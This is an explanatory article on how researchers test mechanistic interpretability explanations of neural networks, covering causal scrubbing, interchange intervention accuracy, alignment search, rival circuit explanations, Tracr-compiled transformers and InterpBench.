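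Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, welcomed the method but worried that it sets too high a bar for what counts as a real circuit. He discussed this with Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. The argument for a high bar is that small models do most of what large ones do, at least as measured by average loss. By a rough estimate in the discussion, an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than 98% of its performance, relative to simple word statistics, describes a model no better than GPT-3.5. It could therefore miss any dangerous behaviour and everything that makes GPT-4 more capable.

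One reply was that the gap between two models may lie in a few crucial places, which a good explanation could cover without reaching 98% everywhere. Another was that the test itself causes some of the lost performance. If one head normally cancels part of another's output, resampling the two separately breaks the cancellation and disturbs every later layer. Defenders of the method still count this loss against the explanation, because a complete one would have mentioned the cancellation. That is fair if the explanation claims to be complete, but less fair if it is only meant to establish the main steps. A single percentage doesn't distinguish a missing step from a missing side effect.

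### Cost and current use

The full algorithm also takes a lot of computation. It recomputes each part for every path from that part to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with depth. For example, if three parts matter in each layer of a 12-layer network, information can pass through one of the three or skip the layer, which gives four options per layer and about 16.8 million paths. Redwood's researchers knew of the problem and tried several times to fix it. Shlegeris gave other reasons why few people had built on the method: it is annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and researchers in the field give little attention to whether their explanations are faithful.

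Simpler tests have taken over much of causal scrubbing's role. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), later work tested only whether a given path matters for the task, not what the parts on that path mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as the two popular ways to validate a circuit. But *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which has AI agents design experiments to test explanations of circuit components, doesn't mention causal scrubbing. It suggests that the agents use activation patching, mean ablation and interchange interventions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI relied mainly on mean ablation, but acknowledged that full confidence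 in their circuits would require some variant of causal scrubbing.

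## Interchange interventions and rival programs

Unlike causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should make no difference to the output, an interchange intervention swaps activations that should change it in a particular way. The researcher checks whether the network's output changes as the program predicts. The test comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model accurately simplifies a more detailed one. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with an example from arithmetic.

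### Swapping a sum

A network receives three digits and outputs their sum. The proposed program adds the first two digits and then the third:

```
s      = a + b
output = s + c
```

The correspondence matches s to the activation at some location L in the network. The test needs two inputs, for example 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source. In the program, s is set to its value on the source, 9, while c keeps its value from the base, 3, so the program outputs 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the researcher records the activation at L on the source, then runs the network on the base and replaces the activation at L with the recorded one. If the description is right, the network outputs 12, which is not the correct answer for either input.

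A different output would point to a different role for L. The table assumes that the rest of the network adds whatever L doesn't supply:

| What L supplies | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 4, 5, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 14 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 17 |

A rival program that adds b and c first also predicts 12 with the first source, so one successful swap doesn't distinguish the two programs. Geiger, Lu and colleagues require the outputs of the program and the network to agree for every pair of base and source. With three digits there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. If the outputs agree for every pair, and the same holds for the program's other variables, the program is a causal abstraction of the network.

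This test is stricter than probing, an older method in which researchers train a small model to predict a variable from the activations. A probe can find a + b at a location that later layers ignore, where a swap would leave the output at 6.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely agree with a program on every pair, so researchers report the share of pairs on which they do. This is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

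```
IIA = (number of pairs where N(base, L from source) = P(base, s from source))
      / (number of pairs tested)
```

N is the network's output after its swap, and P is the program's output after the matching swap. *Causal Abstraction* points out that if the base and the source are always the same input, the formula reduces to ordinary match accuracy.

Suppose L holds a + b in the program but b + c in the network. After an interchange, their outputs agree only when a and c change by the same amount between base and source. That happens in 67,000 of the million pairs, so the IIA is 6.7%. If the output were yes or no, a wrong program could agree on about half of the pairs by chance, so a score of 78% is much weaker evidence for a yes-or-no task than for a sum.

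Causal scrubbing, by contrast, may replace the network's activation at L on 1, 2, 3 with the one from 0, 3, 9, because a + b is 3 on both, and the output should stay at 6. *Causal Abstraction* notes that scrubbing never changes a variable in the program to see what happens. A copy of a + b that the network doesn't use would pass this test, and scrubbing reveals that it is unused only by also scrambling everything outside the program. An interchange intervention reveals this directly, because the program predicts 12 and the network outputs 6.

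Errors also can't cancel out in IIA, since every pair counts as a match or a mismatch. But the rest of the network keeps running normally on the base input, so the test is weaker evidence that the program is complete. For example, a program can leave out the negative name mover heads without lowering its score, as long as they don't change the top answer.

### Finding the matching activation

Researchers have to search for the location L. Geiger, Lu and colleagues tried one candidate after another in two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The network based on the language model BERT was 88% accurate and partly followed the proposed program, while the other was 46% accurate and did not follow it.

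Such a search fails when a variable has no neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q" using two neurons:

```
neuron 1 = 0.94·p − 0.34·q
neuron 2 = 0.34·p + 0.94·q
answer   = True if neuron 1 + neuron 2 > 1.8
```

With the base p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 1, swapping p should change the answer from False to True:

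| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |
| Base with neuron 1 from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | False |
| Base with the direction for p from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

Neuron 1 mixes p with q, so swapping its value doesn't swap p. But 0.94 × neuron 1 + 0.34 × neuron 2 always equals p. This combination is a direction in the space of activations, and swapping the value along it gives the predicted answer. In effect, the researcher rotates the activations by 20 degrees, swaps one number and rotates them back.

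In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues find it with a method called distributed alignment search:

1. Rotate the base and source activations with a matrix R.
2. Copy the first k numbers of the rotated source into the rotated base.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network continue from there.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the network's output moves closer to the program's prediction.

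The network's own weights stay fixed. The k numbers form a subspace, which is a single direction when k is 1. At first, researchers had to choose k by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) replaced this choice with a mask of values between 0 and 1, which training adjusts along with R.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects are the same in both pairs or different in both. The program checks whether the objects in each pair are the same, then compares the two results. They found a rotation with an IIA of 100%, although the program did not match any separate groups of neurons.

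### A perfect score for an unfinished step

Their second experiment also reached 100%, but the score was misleading. A language model had to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. The program has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". The subspace that matched this variable split into two smaller parts, one for the identity of each word. The model had stored both words but had not yet computed whether one entails the other.

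The swap succeeds anyway, because carrying over both words carries over their relation too. Likewise, if L held a and b separately, the network would still output 12, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network had already added them. To find out, the researcher has to look for a part of L that carries a alone, where a swap would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found no such parts in the network that compares objects, so they had better grounds for saying that it had computed the comparisons.

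### Many programs for one small network

When several descriptions pass, a high score doesn't single out any of them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in networks small enough to test every possibility. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes the XOR of two bits. XOR can be built from simpler gates in many ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas made of AND, OR and NOT gates that are short enough for a network of depth three.

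They searched from circuits to programs and from programs to circuits. In the first search, they removed parts of the network, kept every circuit that still computed XOR perfectly, and listed all the ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. In the second, they took two of the formulas and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate gates with an IIA of 100%.

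| Search | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Consistent labellings per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Circuit and labelling combined | 45,543 |
| Perfect correspondences for two programs | 159, with some for each program |

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect correspondences rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect correspondence. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates.

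These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same program in different neurons, and they count a circuit with one unnecessary connection separately from the same circuit without it. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so there are just 16 pairs of base and source to test, compared with a million for inputs of three digits. Still, two different formulas scored 100% on the same network, which is a real failure of the test.

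Exhaustive search is impossible in large networks, but Méloux and colleagues found a similar result in a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody has shown whether language models have as many rival explanations. They might have more because they have far more parts, or fewer because they do far more tasks at once.

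### When the correspondence does the work

Rotations are a narrow class of correspondences. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens without that limit. If the correspondence may transform each layer's activations in any reversible way, then any program for a task matches any network that does the task, with an IIA of 100%. The proof makes five assumptions:

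- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- in every layer, different inputs produce different activations;
- in every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the program's steps in order;
- the network gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models. They also show that the second holds almost surely for untrained transformers, if one ignores rounding.

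The sum shows roughly how this is possible. Suppose the activations in a layer identify all three digits. A reversible transformation can then relabel every activation so that one of the new numbers stands for a + b, even if the network never computes that sum separately. After the swap, the new numbers may form a combination that no real input produces. The inverse transformation can map this combination to any unused activation, including one that makes the network output 12. Someone who knows the network well enough can fill in the whole transformation like a lookup table.

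The theorem proves that such a correspondence exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to find one by training flexible non-linear transformations with the same procedure used for the rotations. On the task with four objects, rotations had matched the program well in the early layers and much less well in the third. The non-linear transformations matched it almost perfectly in all three layers, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network does its comparisons. Even on networks with random weights, the non-linear transformations reached an IIA of over 80%.

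They then turned to indirect object identification (IOI), using the Pythia family of language models. Unlike the three steps of Wang and colleagues, their program has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and it outputs the name that occurs only once. The flexible correspondence reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. It also matched the program, though less closely, to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The proof assumes a network that gives the right answers, so it doesn't cover these cases, in which the correspondence itself must have supplied the program.

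For one program, which copies the first object and works out everything else in one step, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed near 50% with every kind of correspondence. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their transformation, since the network does seem to store the first object. So a flexible search doesn't match every program in practice, but a failure may only mean that the search was too weak.

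### What it takes to run a program

The result revives an old argument in philosophy. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if running a program only requires some mapping from physical states to program states, then almost any object runs almost any program. A common response was to require that the mapping also preserve causal relations, so that if a physical state were different, the changes that followed would match the program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger version of the argument, because the theorem holds even with this requirement.

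Under one definition, a network implements a program if two steps can turn its activations into variables with the program's causal structure. The first step redescribes the activations in new variables without losing information. The second groups these variables and ignores some of the detail. Whether a network implements a program can depend on which redescriptions are permitted in the first step, such as only rotations or all reversible functions.

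They compare two programs for the task with four objects:

```
Program 1:  first  = (A1 == A2)
            second = (A3 == A4)
            output = (first == second)

Program 2:  first  = (A1 == A2)
            whole  = ((A1 == A2) == (A3 == A4))
            output = whole
```

Program 2 computes the first comparison separately but never uses the result. It still implements program 1 if we may define "second" as `first == whole`, which always gives the right value. But while we can set "first" to true in program 1 by changing a single value, getting the same effect in program 2 also requires rewriting the line for `whole` so that it compares only A3 and A4.

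Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that program 2 implements program 1 in a minimal sense, since an engineer could use the mapping to control the system. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do with untried inputs or after more training, rather than only how it behaves on one fixed set of inputs and outputs. A contrived mapping gives little help with such predictions.

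This division is sensible, but most of the difficulty now lies in defining "explains" rather than "implements". It means that a program description's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) has no clear meaning until the researcher states which correspondences between program and network the search could choose from.

### Limiting the correspondence

Researchers usually limit the correspondence to rotations or other linear maps, and some evidence supports this. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible correspondence matched the IOI program almost perfectly at every stage of training, and even before training began. The linear one improved roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to a perfect match only at the end. This makes the linear correspondence a much more useful test, because its result depends on what the model has learned.

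There is also a reason to use linear maps. If a variable lies along a direction, the next layer can read it with a weighted sum, so the network plausibly uses that variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a program variable non-linearly. However, they cited small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction. No linear map can separate the two, so a linear search would miss a variable stored this way.

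Sutter and colleagues argue that allowing only linear maps means assuming how the network stores information, which is part of what the research is supposed to find out. But they see no principled limit on complexity once nonlinear maps are allowed. They recommend using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise reporting how the score changes as the maps become more complex. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may learn part of the task.

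For both kinds of map, the researcher can run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights as a control, and report both scores. If the untrained copy also scores 100%, the result provides no evidence that training produced the program.

### Requiring it to hold on new inputs

Another option is to leave the class of maps unrestricted and test the chosen map on inputs that weren't used in the search. The flexible maps did well on new sentences made from the same names. But when Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for the search and another for the test, the IIA was low. An ordinary held-out test set therefore didn't expose the overfitting. The test inputs had to differ from the search inputs in a way that shouldn't matter to the program.

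Geiger, Harding and Icard give a similar argument for this demand. A child learns to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, and we suspect that the child uses program 1. If so, replacing the faces with arrows should make no difference as long as the child can tell the arrows apart, because the child can apply the same comparison to them. A variable that the child really uses will take the right value for arrows too, but we have no reason to expect that of a variable we built from a table of shapes and faces.

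This demand can conflict with exactness. Suppose a network follows program 1 except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. A program with an exception for that pair matches the network perfectly, but Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that program 1 may explain more, because it is simpler and lets us describe the odd case as an error. A reader who wants to predict the network's mistakes also needs the exception, and it seems best to state it separately from the main program.

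### Accepting several descriptions

Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting every program that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it, even if there are several. Physicists already accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and predict the same motions. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a preference for simplicity would settle which program to choose, since it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation because it has one more node.

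Two programs that agree on every input and every swap anyone cares about are equally good for prediction. But a safety case may rest on a claim such as "the model never computes whether it is being tested", and two programs can agree on all the tests so far while only one of them contains a variable for whether the model is being tested. The researcher then needs a new experiment on which the two programs give different results, like the swap from the source input 4, 5, 8 in the sum example.

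### Locating the inputs where a program holds

An intermediate score is hard to interpret because it doesn't show which swaps failed. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a method that sorts the inputs by whether swaps between them work. The method connects two inputs if swapping in either direction gives the predicted output, then looks for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.

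They trained GPT-2 small to compute "(x and y) or z", where x, y and z are simple comparisons between tokens. They began with a deliberately crude program whose only variable is the final answer. At one location in layer 7, this variable had an IIA of about 78%. The sorting produced two groups of inputs, one where "x and y" was false and one where it was true. Swaps worked well within each group and badly between them.

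The location seems to carry only z. When "x and y" is false on both inputs, the answer equals z, so swapping z has the same effect as swapping the answer. When "x and y" is true on both, the answer is true whatever z is, so the swap again gives the predicted answer. When the inputs differ on "x and y", swapping z gives the predicted answer only half the time. Since x and y are each true half the time, the inputs agree on "x and y" in 62.5% of pairs and differ in 37.5%, which gives an expected IIA of 81%, close to the measured value. A crude program can thus score about 80% at a location that doesn't hold its only variable.

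Li and colleagues then added "x and y" to the program as a variable, found a location that matched it almost perfectly, and repeated the procedure until they had recovered the whole formula. Because the method picks groups in which swaps succeed, a high score within a group is expected. A classifier could also predict which group a new input belongs to, which is better evidence. The method discards inputs that the network gets wrong, so it can't show whether a program predicts the network's mistakes.

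### Swaps that produce unnatural activations

A swap can also put the network into a state that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If the natural activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around zero, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. With enough swaps, the same happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods, including the one with a learned mask, and found that each produced activations measurably different from natural ones.

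An unnatural activation created by a swap often does no harm, because the difference doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues describe two cases in which it does. The activation may trigger a pathway that real inputs never use and happen to produce the predicted output, so the test confirms a mechanism that plays no part in normal operation. Or the swap may change behaviour that the test doesn't measure, so the network gives the expected answer in the test but would act differently in another context. Harm also depends on the claim being tested, since a difference that doesn't affect the final output can still invalidate a claim about the layers in between.

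Their remedy is to penalize altered activations that diverge from natural ones during the search for the correspondence. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced this divergence without lowering the IIA. In small synthetic tasks, a version applied only to the directions that matter also improved results on unfamiliar inputs. They present the penalty as a first step. It might also limit the lookup-table trick, which depends on sending odd combinations to convenient activations, though they did not set out to test that.

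### Confidence intervals for the score

Researchers usually estimate an IIA from a few thousand swaps, and they may check the result along the way and stop when it seems good enough. Stopping this way makes ordinary confidence intervals invalid. In July 2026 Asiaee adapted intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks. A version that accounts for how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than the simplest version.

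The kind of swap mattered more than the number of runs when Asiaee tested a compressed version of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The compressed network kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer, and Asiaee compared it with the original under matching swaps. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to establish agreement of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 69% of the time. A reported IIA is therefore incomplete without a description of the swaps.

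Asiaee also tested circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small by copying the activations of some attention heads from a normal prompt into a corrupted one. A circuit of three heads restored 96.4% of the behaviour on average, and one of thirteen heads restored 97.2%. About 100 runs were enough to show that each circuit restores at least 90%.

The guarantee covers one claim chosen in advance. Someone who tries 50 correspondences and reports the best has to divide the permitted error by 50, so a 5% risk becomes 0.1% for each. An explanation can also be wrong despite a narrow interval. The flexible correspondences that matched untrained language models would have a very narrow interval just below 100%.

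## Transformers compiled from known programs

Nobody knows for certain how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" over "John". If a test rejects the three-step program of Wang and colleagues, the program may be wrong or the test may be too strict, and if it accepts the program, the test may be too lenient. To measure how often a test is wrong, researchers need to try it with true and false descriptions of networks whose programs they already know. The hand-built computations that revealed errors that causal scrubbing misses did this on a very small scale.

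Lindner and colleagues compare doing interpretability research without networks whose workings are already known to designing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar object. Their compiler, Tracr, turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that runs it, without any training.

### From code to weights

One of their examples computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x":

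```
is_x       = 1 if tokens == "x" else 0
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input x a c x, the variables take these values:

| token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **is_x** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **frac_prevs** | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph. `tokens` and `indices` are the starting points, `frac_prevs` is the end point, and each operation is a node.
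2. It lists the values that each variable can take, such as 0 and 1 for `is_x`. The list is always finite because the vocabulary and the maximum length are.
3. It translates each operation separately. Here `is_x` becomes an MLP, while the `select` and `aggregate` lines become the W_QK and W_OV matrices of one attention head.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each part comes after the ones it depends on.
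5. It gives every variable its own section of the residual stream, which no other variable uses in any layer.
6. It combines the parts that share a layer and writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 numbers per position. Twelve of them encode the token, its position and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, so anyone can read these variables directly from the activations. Tracr's transformers always begin with attention, but this program needs an MLP first, so the network's first attention layer and last MLP do nothing.

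Tracr does not accept every RASP program. It can't combine two selectors with `or`, as Weiss and colleagues did to count tokens, because an attention head has no equivalent operation. Instead, it has a built-in operation that counts the marked positions in each row of a selector and compiles to an attention layer followed by an MLP. With changes like this, Lindner and colleagues could compile programs for all the tasks that Weiss and colleagues describe. The compiled transformers have no layer normalisation.

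The counting operation makes sorting easy when no number occurs twice. For the list 4, 2, 7, the program counts how many numbers are smaller than each one and stores the counts 1, 0, 2 in the variable `target_pos`. A second attention layer then moves each number to its target position, producing 2, 4, 7.

### Squeezing the variables together

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own dimension. They seem to store more features than they have dimensions by letting features overlap, which researchers call superposition. To study this in compiled networks, Lindner and colleagues trained a single matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, and left all the other weights fixed. The training penalised wrong outputs and any difference between a layer's output and that of the same layer in the original network.

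Some compression did no harm to the program that computes the share of "x". The matrix mostly kept separate dimensions for the three variables that matter: the input dimension for "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. It dropped the dimensions for the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't need to tell apart, and the position variables overlapped. The input dimension for "x" also shared some space with `is_x`, which carries nearly the same information.

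The compressed sorting network sorted almost perfectly, but the outputs of its layers stayed clearly different from those of the compiled network. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to `target_pos`. The compiled network stores a target position as a row of zeros with a single 1, so position 2 out of five might be [0, 0, 1, 0, 0]. The compressed network seems to store it as one number on a scale.

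The compressed network may still follow the sorting program at the level of "count the smaller numbers, then move". But Tracr's labels no longer match what each dimension holds, so the network is less useful for checking other methods. This happened even though training could change only one matrix and rewarded staying close to the original. Ordinary training leaves a network far freer to depart from a program that someone has in mind.

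### Training a network to follow a program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *INTERPBENCH* that compiled networks are too unlike trained ones to be good test cases. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and their features don't overlap. A method tuned on such networks might depend on these properties. Compressing the residual stream doesn't solve the problem, because parts that were entirely zero before compression stay in the network.

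They therefore train new transformers to follow the compiled programs. They build on interchange intervention training, which makes the same swap in the program and in the network and penalises the network if its output differs from the program's. On its own, this method does not constrain the parts of the network that have no counterpart in the program.

Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up the outputs of three parts. Part A is matched to the program and outputs 3x + 2. Parts B and C should be idle, but B outputs x and C outputs −x. With x = 2 as the base and x = 5 as the source:

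| Swap | A | B | C | Network's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 2 | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| A from the source | 17 | 2 | −2 | 17 | 17 |
| B from the source | 8 | 5 | −2 | 11 | 8 |

Swaps of A never reveal that B and C are active. Strict interchange intervention training, the version that Gupta and colleagues introduce, swaps the unmatched parts as well and penalises any effect on the output:

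```
loss = error on ordinary inputs
     + error after swapping a matched part
     + w · error after swapping an unmatched part
```

The weight w lies between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. Training for each of the 16 main models continued until all swaps of both kinds gave the right output on a validation set. The networks have up to four heads per layer, while compiled networks usually have one or two, so some heads can be idle. In control networks trained without the third term, parts outside the circuit often affected the output.

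The InterpBench collection contains 85 transformers that follow compiled programs and one that follows a simplified version of the program for indirect object identification. It takes 59 of the programs from *TracrBench*, a dataset of 121 RASP programs that Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) collected and checked by hand. They had hoped that language models would write most of the programs, but GPT-4-turbo, a leading model at the time, got only 57 of 101 right.

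The training doesn't always work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports applying it to 30 candidates from TracrBench and keeping the eight that passed a check. The programs that passed may be the ones that suit this kind of network. Mueller and colleagues add that InterpBench's tasks are relatively simple because people had to write the circuits.

Gupta and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that their networks are realistic. In one example, the weights had nearly the same distribution as those of a transformer trained on the task in the ordinary way. The two kinds of network also lost accuracy similarly when the parts that a discovery method rejected were removed. But the ordinary networks in these comparisons were also small and did only one task each, so the evidence doesn't extend to language models.

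There is also some doubt about which programs these networks run, because the strict training uses interchange interventions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that a swap can succeed even when a part holds only the values needed to compute a variable, rather than the variable itself. InterpBench is therefore a better guide to which heads and MLPs matter than to what each one holds.

### How discovery methods scored

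InterpBench makes it possible to score methods that search for circuits automatically. Gupta and colleagues compared five of them on their 16 main models:

- ACDC replaces the signal on one connection at a time and removes the connection if the output hardly changes.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes.
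- EAP with integrated gradients averages such estimates over several steps between two inputs.
- Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches parts off, in one version for whole components and in another for single connections.

Each method ranks the connections by importance. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it, so random guessing scores 0.5. ACDC did significantly better than every other method except EAP with integrated gradients, which did about equally well. Plain EAP did poorly. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. InterpBench did show one, with an ACDC score beating a score from the component version of subnetwork probing about 74% of the time.

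However, this ranking may be partly due to the training method. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. That could explain why EAP and subnetwork probing, which both rely on gradients, did worse than ACDC, which doesn't. The two gradient-based methods might do better on an ordinary network.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* uses 84 of these networks for the next step, explaining what the parts of a circuit do. An agent receives a circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. It proposes a role for each part, tests it with experiments, and starts again if the experiments refute it. These networks are useful here because the agent can't have read a published explanation of their circuits, whereas it could recite one for a famous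 circuit.

The best agents chose the right one of five role labels for 79% of the parts and described the whole task correctly for 83% of the circuits. The labels are coarse, and always choosing the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. For written descriptions of single parts, the best score was 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents mostly formed reasonable hypotheses but failed to test them properly, because their experiments were incomplete or their code crashed. The correct answers come from the RASP programs, so an agent would lose marks for accurately describing a part whose contents differ slightly from the program's variable.

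### Recovering the source code

A compiler can also produce training data. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a transformer to translate the weights back into code. The trained transformer reads each weight matrix like a word in a text and writes the program one piece at a time.

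On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced the code exactly 26% of the time. For another 47%, its code differed from the original but gave the same outputs. In one case it confused the absolute value of a number with a function that turns negative numbers into zero. This didn't affect the output, because the number was a count and could never be negative.

The total of 73% is less impressive than it sounds, because matching a program's outputs is much easier than recovering its steps. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the training data, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on all 1,000 test inputs.

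Success with compiled weights is also weak evidence that a decompiler will work on trained networks. Tracr translates each operation with hand-made building blocks, which a decompiler can learn to recognise. Ordinary training produces dense weights with no such pattern, and nobody has hundreds of thousands of trained networks paired with their correct programs for a decompiler to learn from. Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge the difference in the weights, and add that their decompiler has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. Huang and colleagues' method is more promising for trained networks because it rewrites a network's own weights and needs no examples of correct programs.

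### Does training find the program?

Compiling a program proves that some setting of a transformer's weights runs it. Training might still arrive at a different setting that does the task another way. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, tested this in 2026 on a task for which theorists had already written a program, in a version of RASP where every value is true or false. The task is to add 1 to a binary number:

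```
bit    = the input bit at this position
carry  = 1 if all the bits to its right are 1, else 0
output = 1 if exactly one of bit and carry is 1, else 0
```

For 1011, which is 11 in ordinary notation, the program gives 1100, or 12:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **bit** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **carry** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **output** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on numbers of up to 24 bits, without any hint of the program. The transformers got every test number right. The researchers then used distributed alignment search to look for each variable along a single direction in the activations. With 16-bit numbers, the interchange intervention accuracy was:

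| Location | bit | carry | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 98% | 53% | 52% |
| First MLP | 83% | 96% | 59% |
| Second attention layer | 72% | 69% | 64% |
| Second MLP | 66% | 92% | 97% |

Each variable matched best at the place expected from the program: the bit in attention, the carry in the first MLP and the output in the second. The same search on an untrained network stayed at chance (50%) for all three. Because the search allowed only a single direction, it also had much less freedom to fit a spurious match than the flexible correspondences that Sutter and colleagues studied.

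The timing also supports the account. The network had memorised its training examples by step 1,800, but solved new ones only at about step 18,600. Shortly before that, the match with the program rose sharply, first for the bit, then the carry and last the output, which is the order in which the variables depend on one another.

The output variable is weaker evidence for the program than the other two, because it is the answer, and any accurate network must hold the answer somewhere near the end. The case for the program therefore depends on the bit and the carry. The three variables also don't describe how attention collects information about the bits to the right, which it must do first because an MLP operates on only one position at a time.

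In one control, Lu and colleagues replaced the last line of the program with "1 if bit or carry is 1" and found that the match for the output fell to 54%. This is puzzling, because a carry seldom travels far, so for random 16-bit numbers the wrong program still gives the right bit at about 94% of positions. By the paper's definition of the score, the match should have stayed high. Unless the test pairs were unusual in some way, this control is weaker evidence against rival programs than it seems.

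The study covers one small model design and mainly one task, though it found a similar result for subtracting 1. Unlike compiling, it shows that training can produce the program that theory provides, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Another approach starts from data with a known structure. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained transformers on sequences from a process that moves at random between four hidden states, and tried to recover the probability of each move from the activations. When the tokens made the states easy to guess, the error was 0.114, far below the 0.379 for shuffled states, but an untrained transformer gave 0.120. Much of the structure was already in the input, so finding it in the activations didn't show that the network had learned it. Training made a clear difference only when the states were harder to guess.

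### When the true circuit depends on the test

Even with a known program, it isn't always obvious which connections belong to the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Joseph Miller and two colleagues, 2024) shows this with the program that computes the share of "x". Its attention head needs `is_x` from the MLP and the token positions directly from the input.

The positions are the same for every input of a given length, so replacing the signal from the input with the signal from another text of the same length changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing the signal with zeros removes the positions from the head, and the program fails. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

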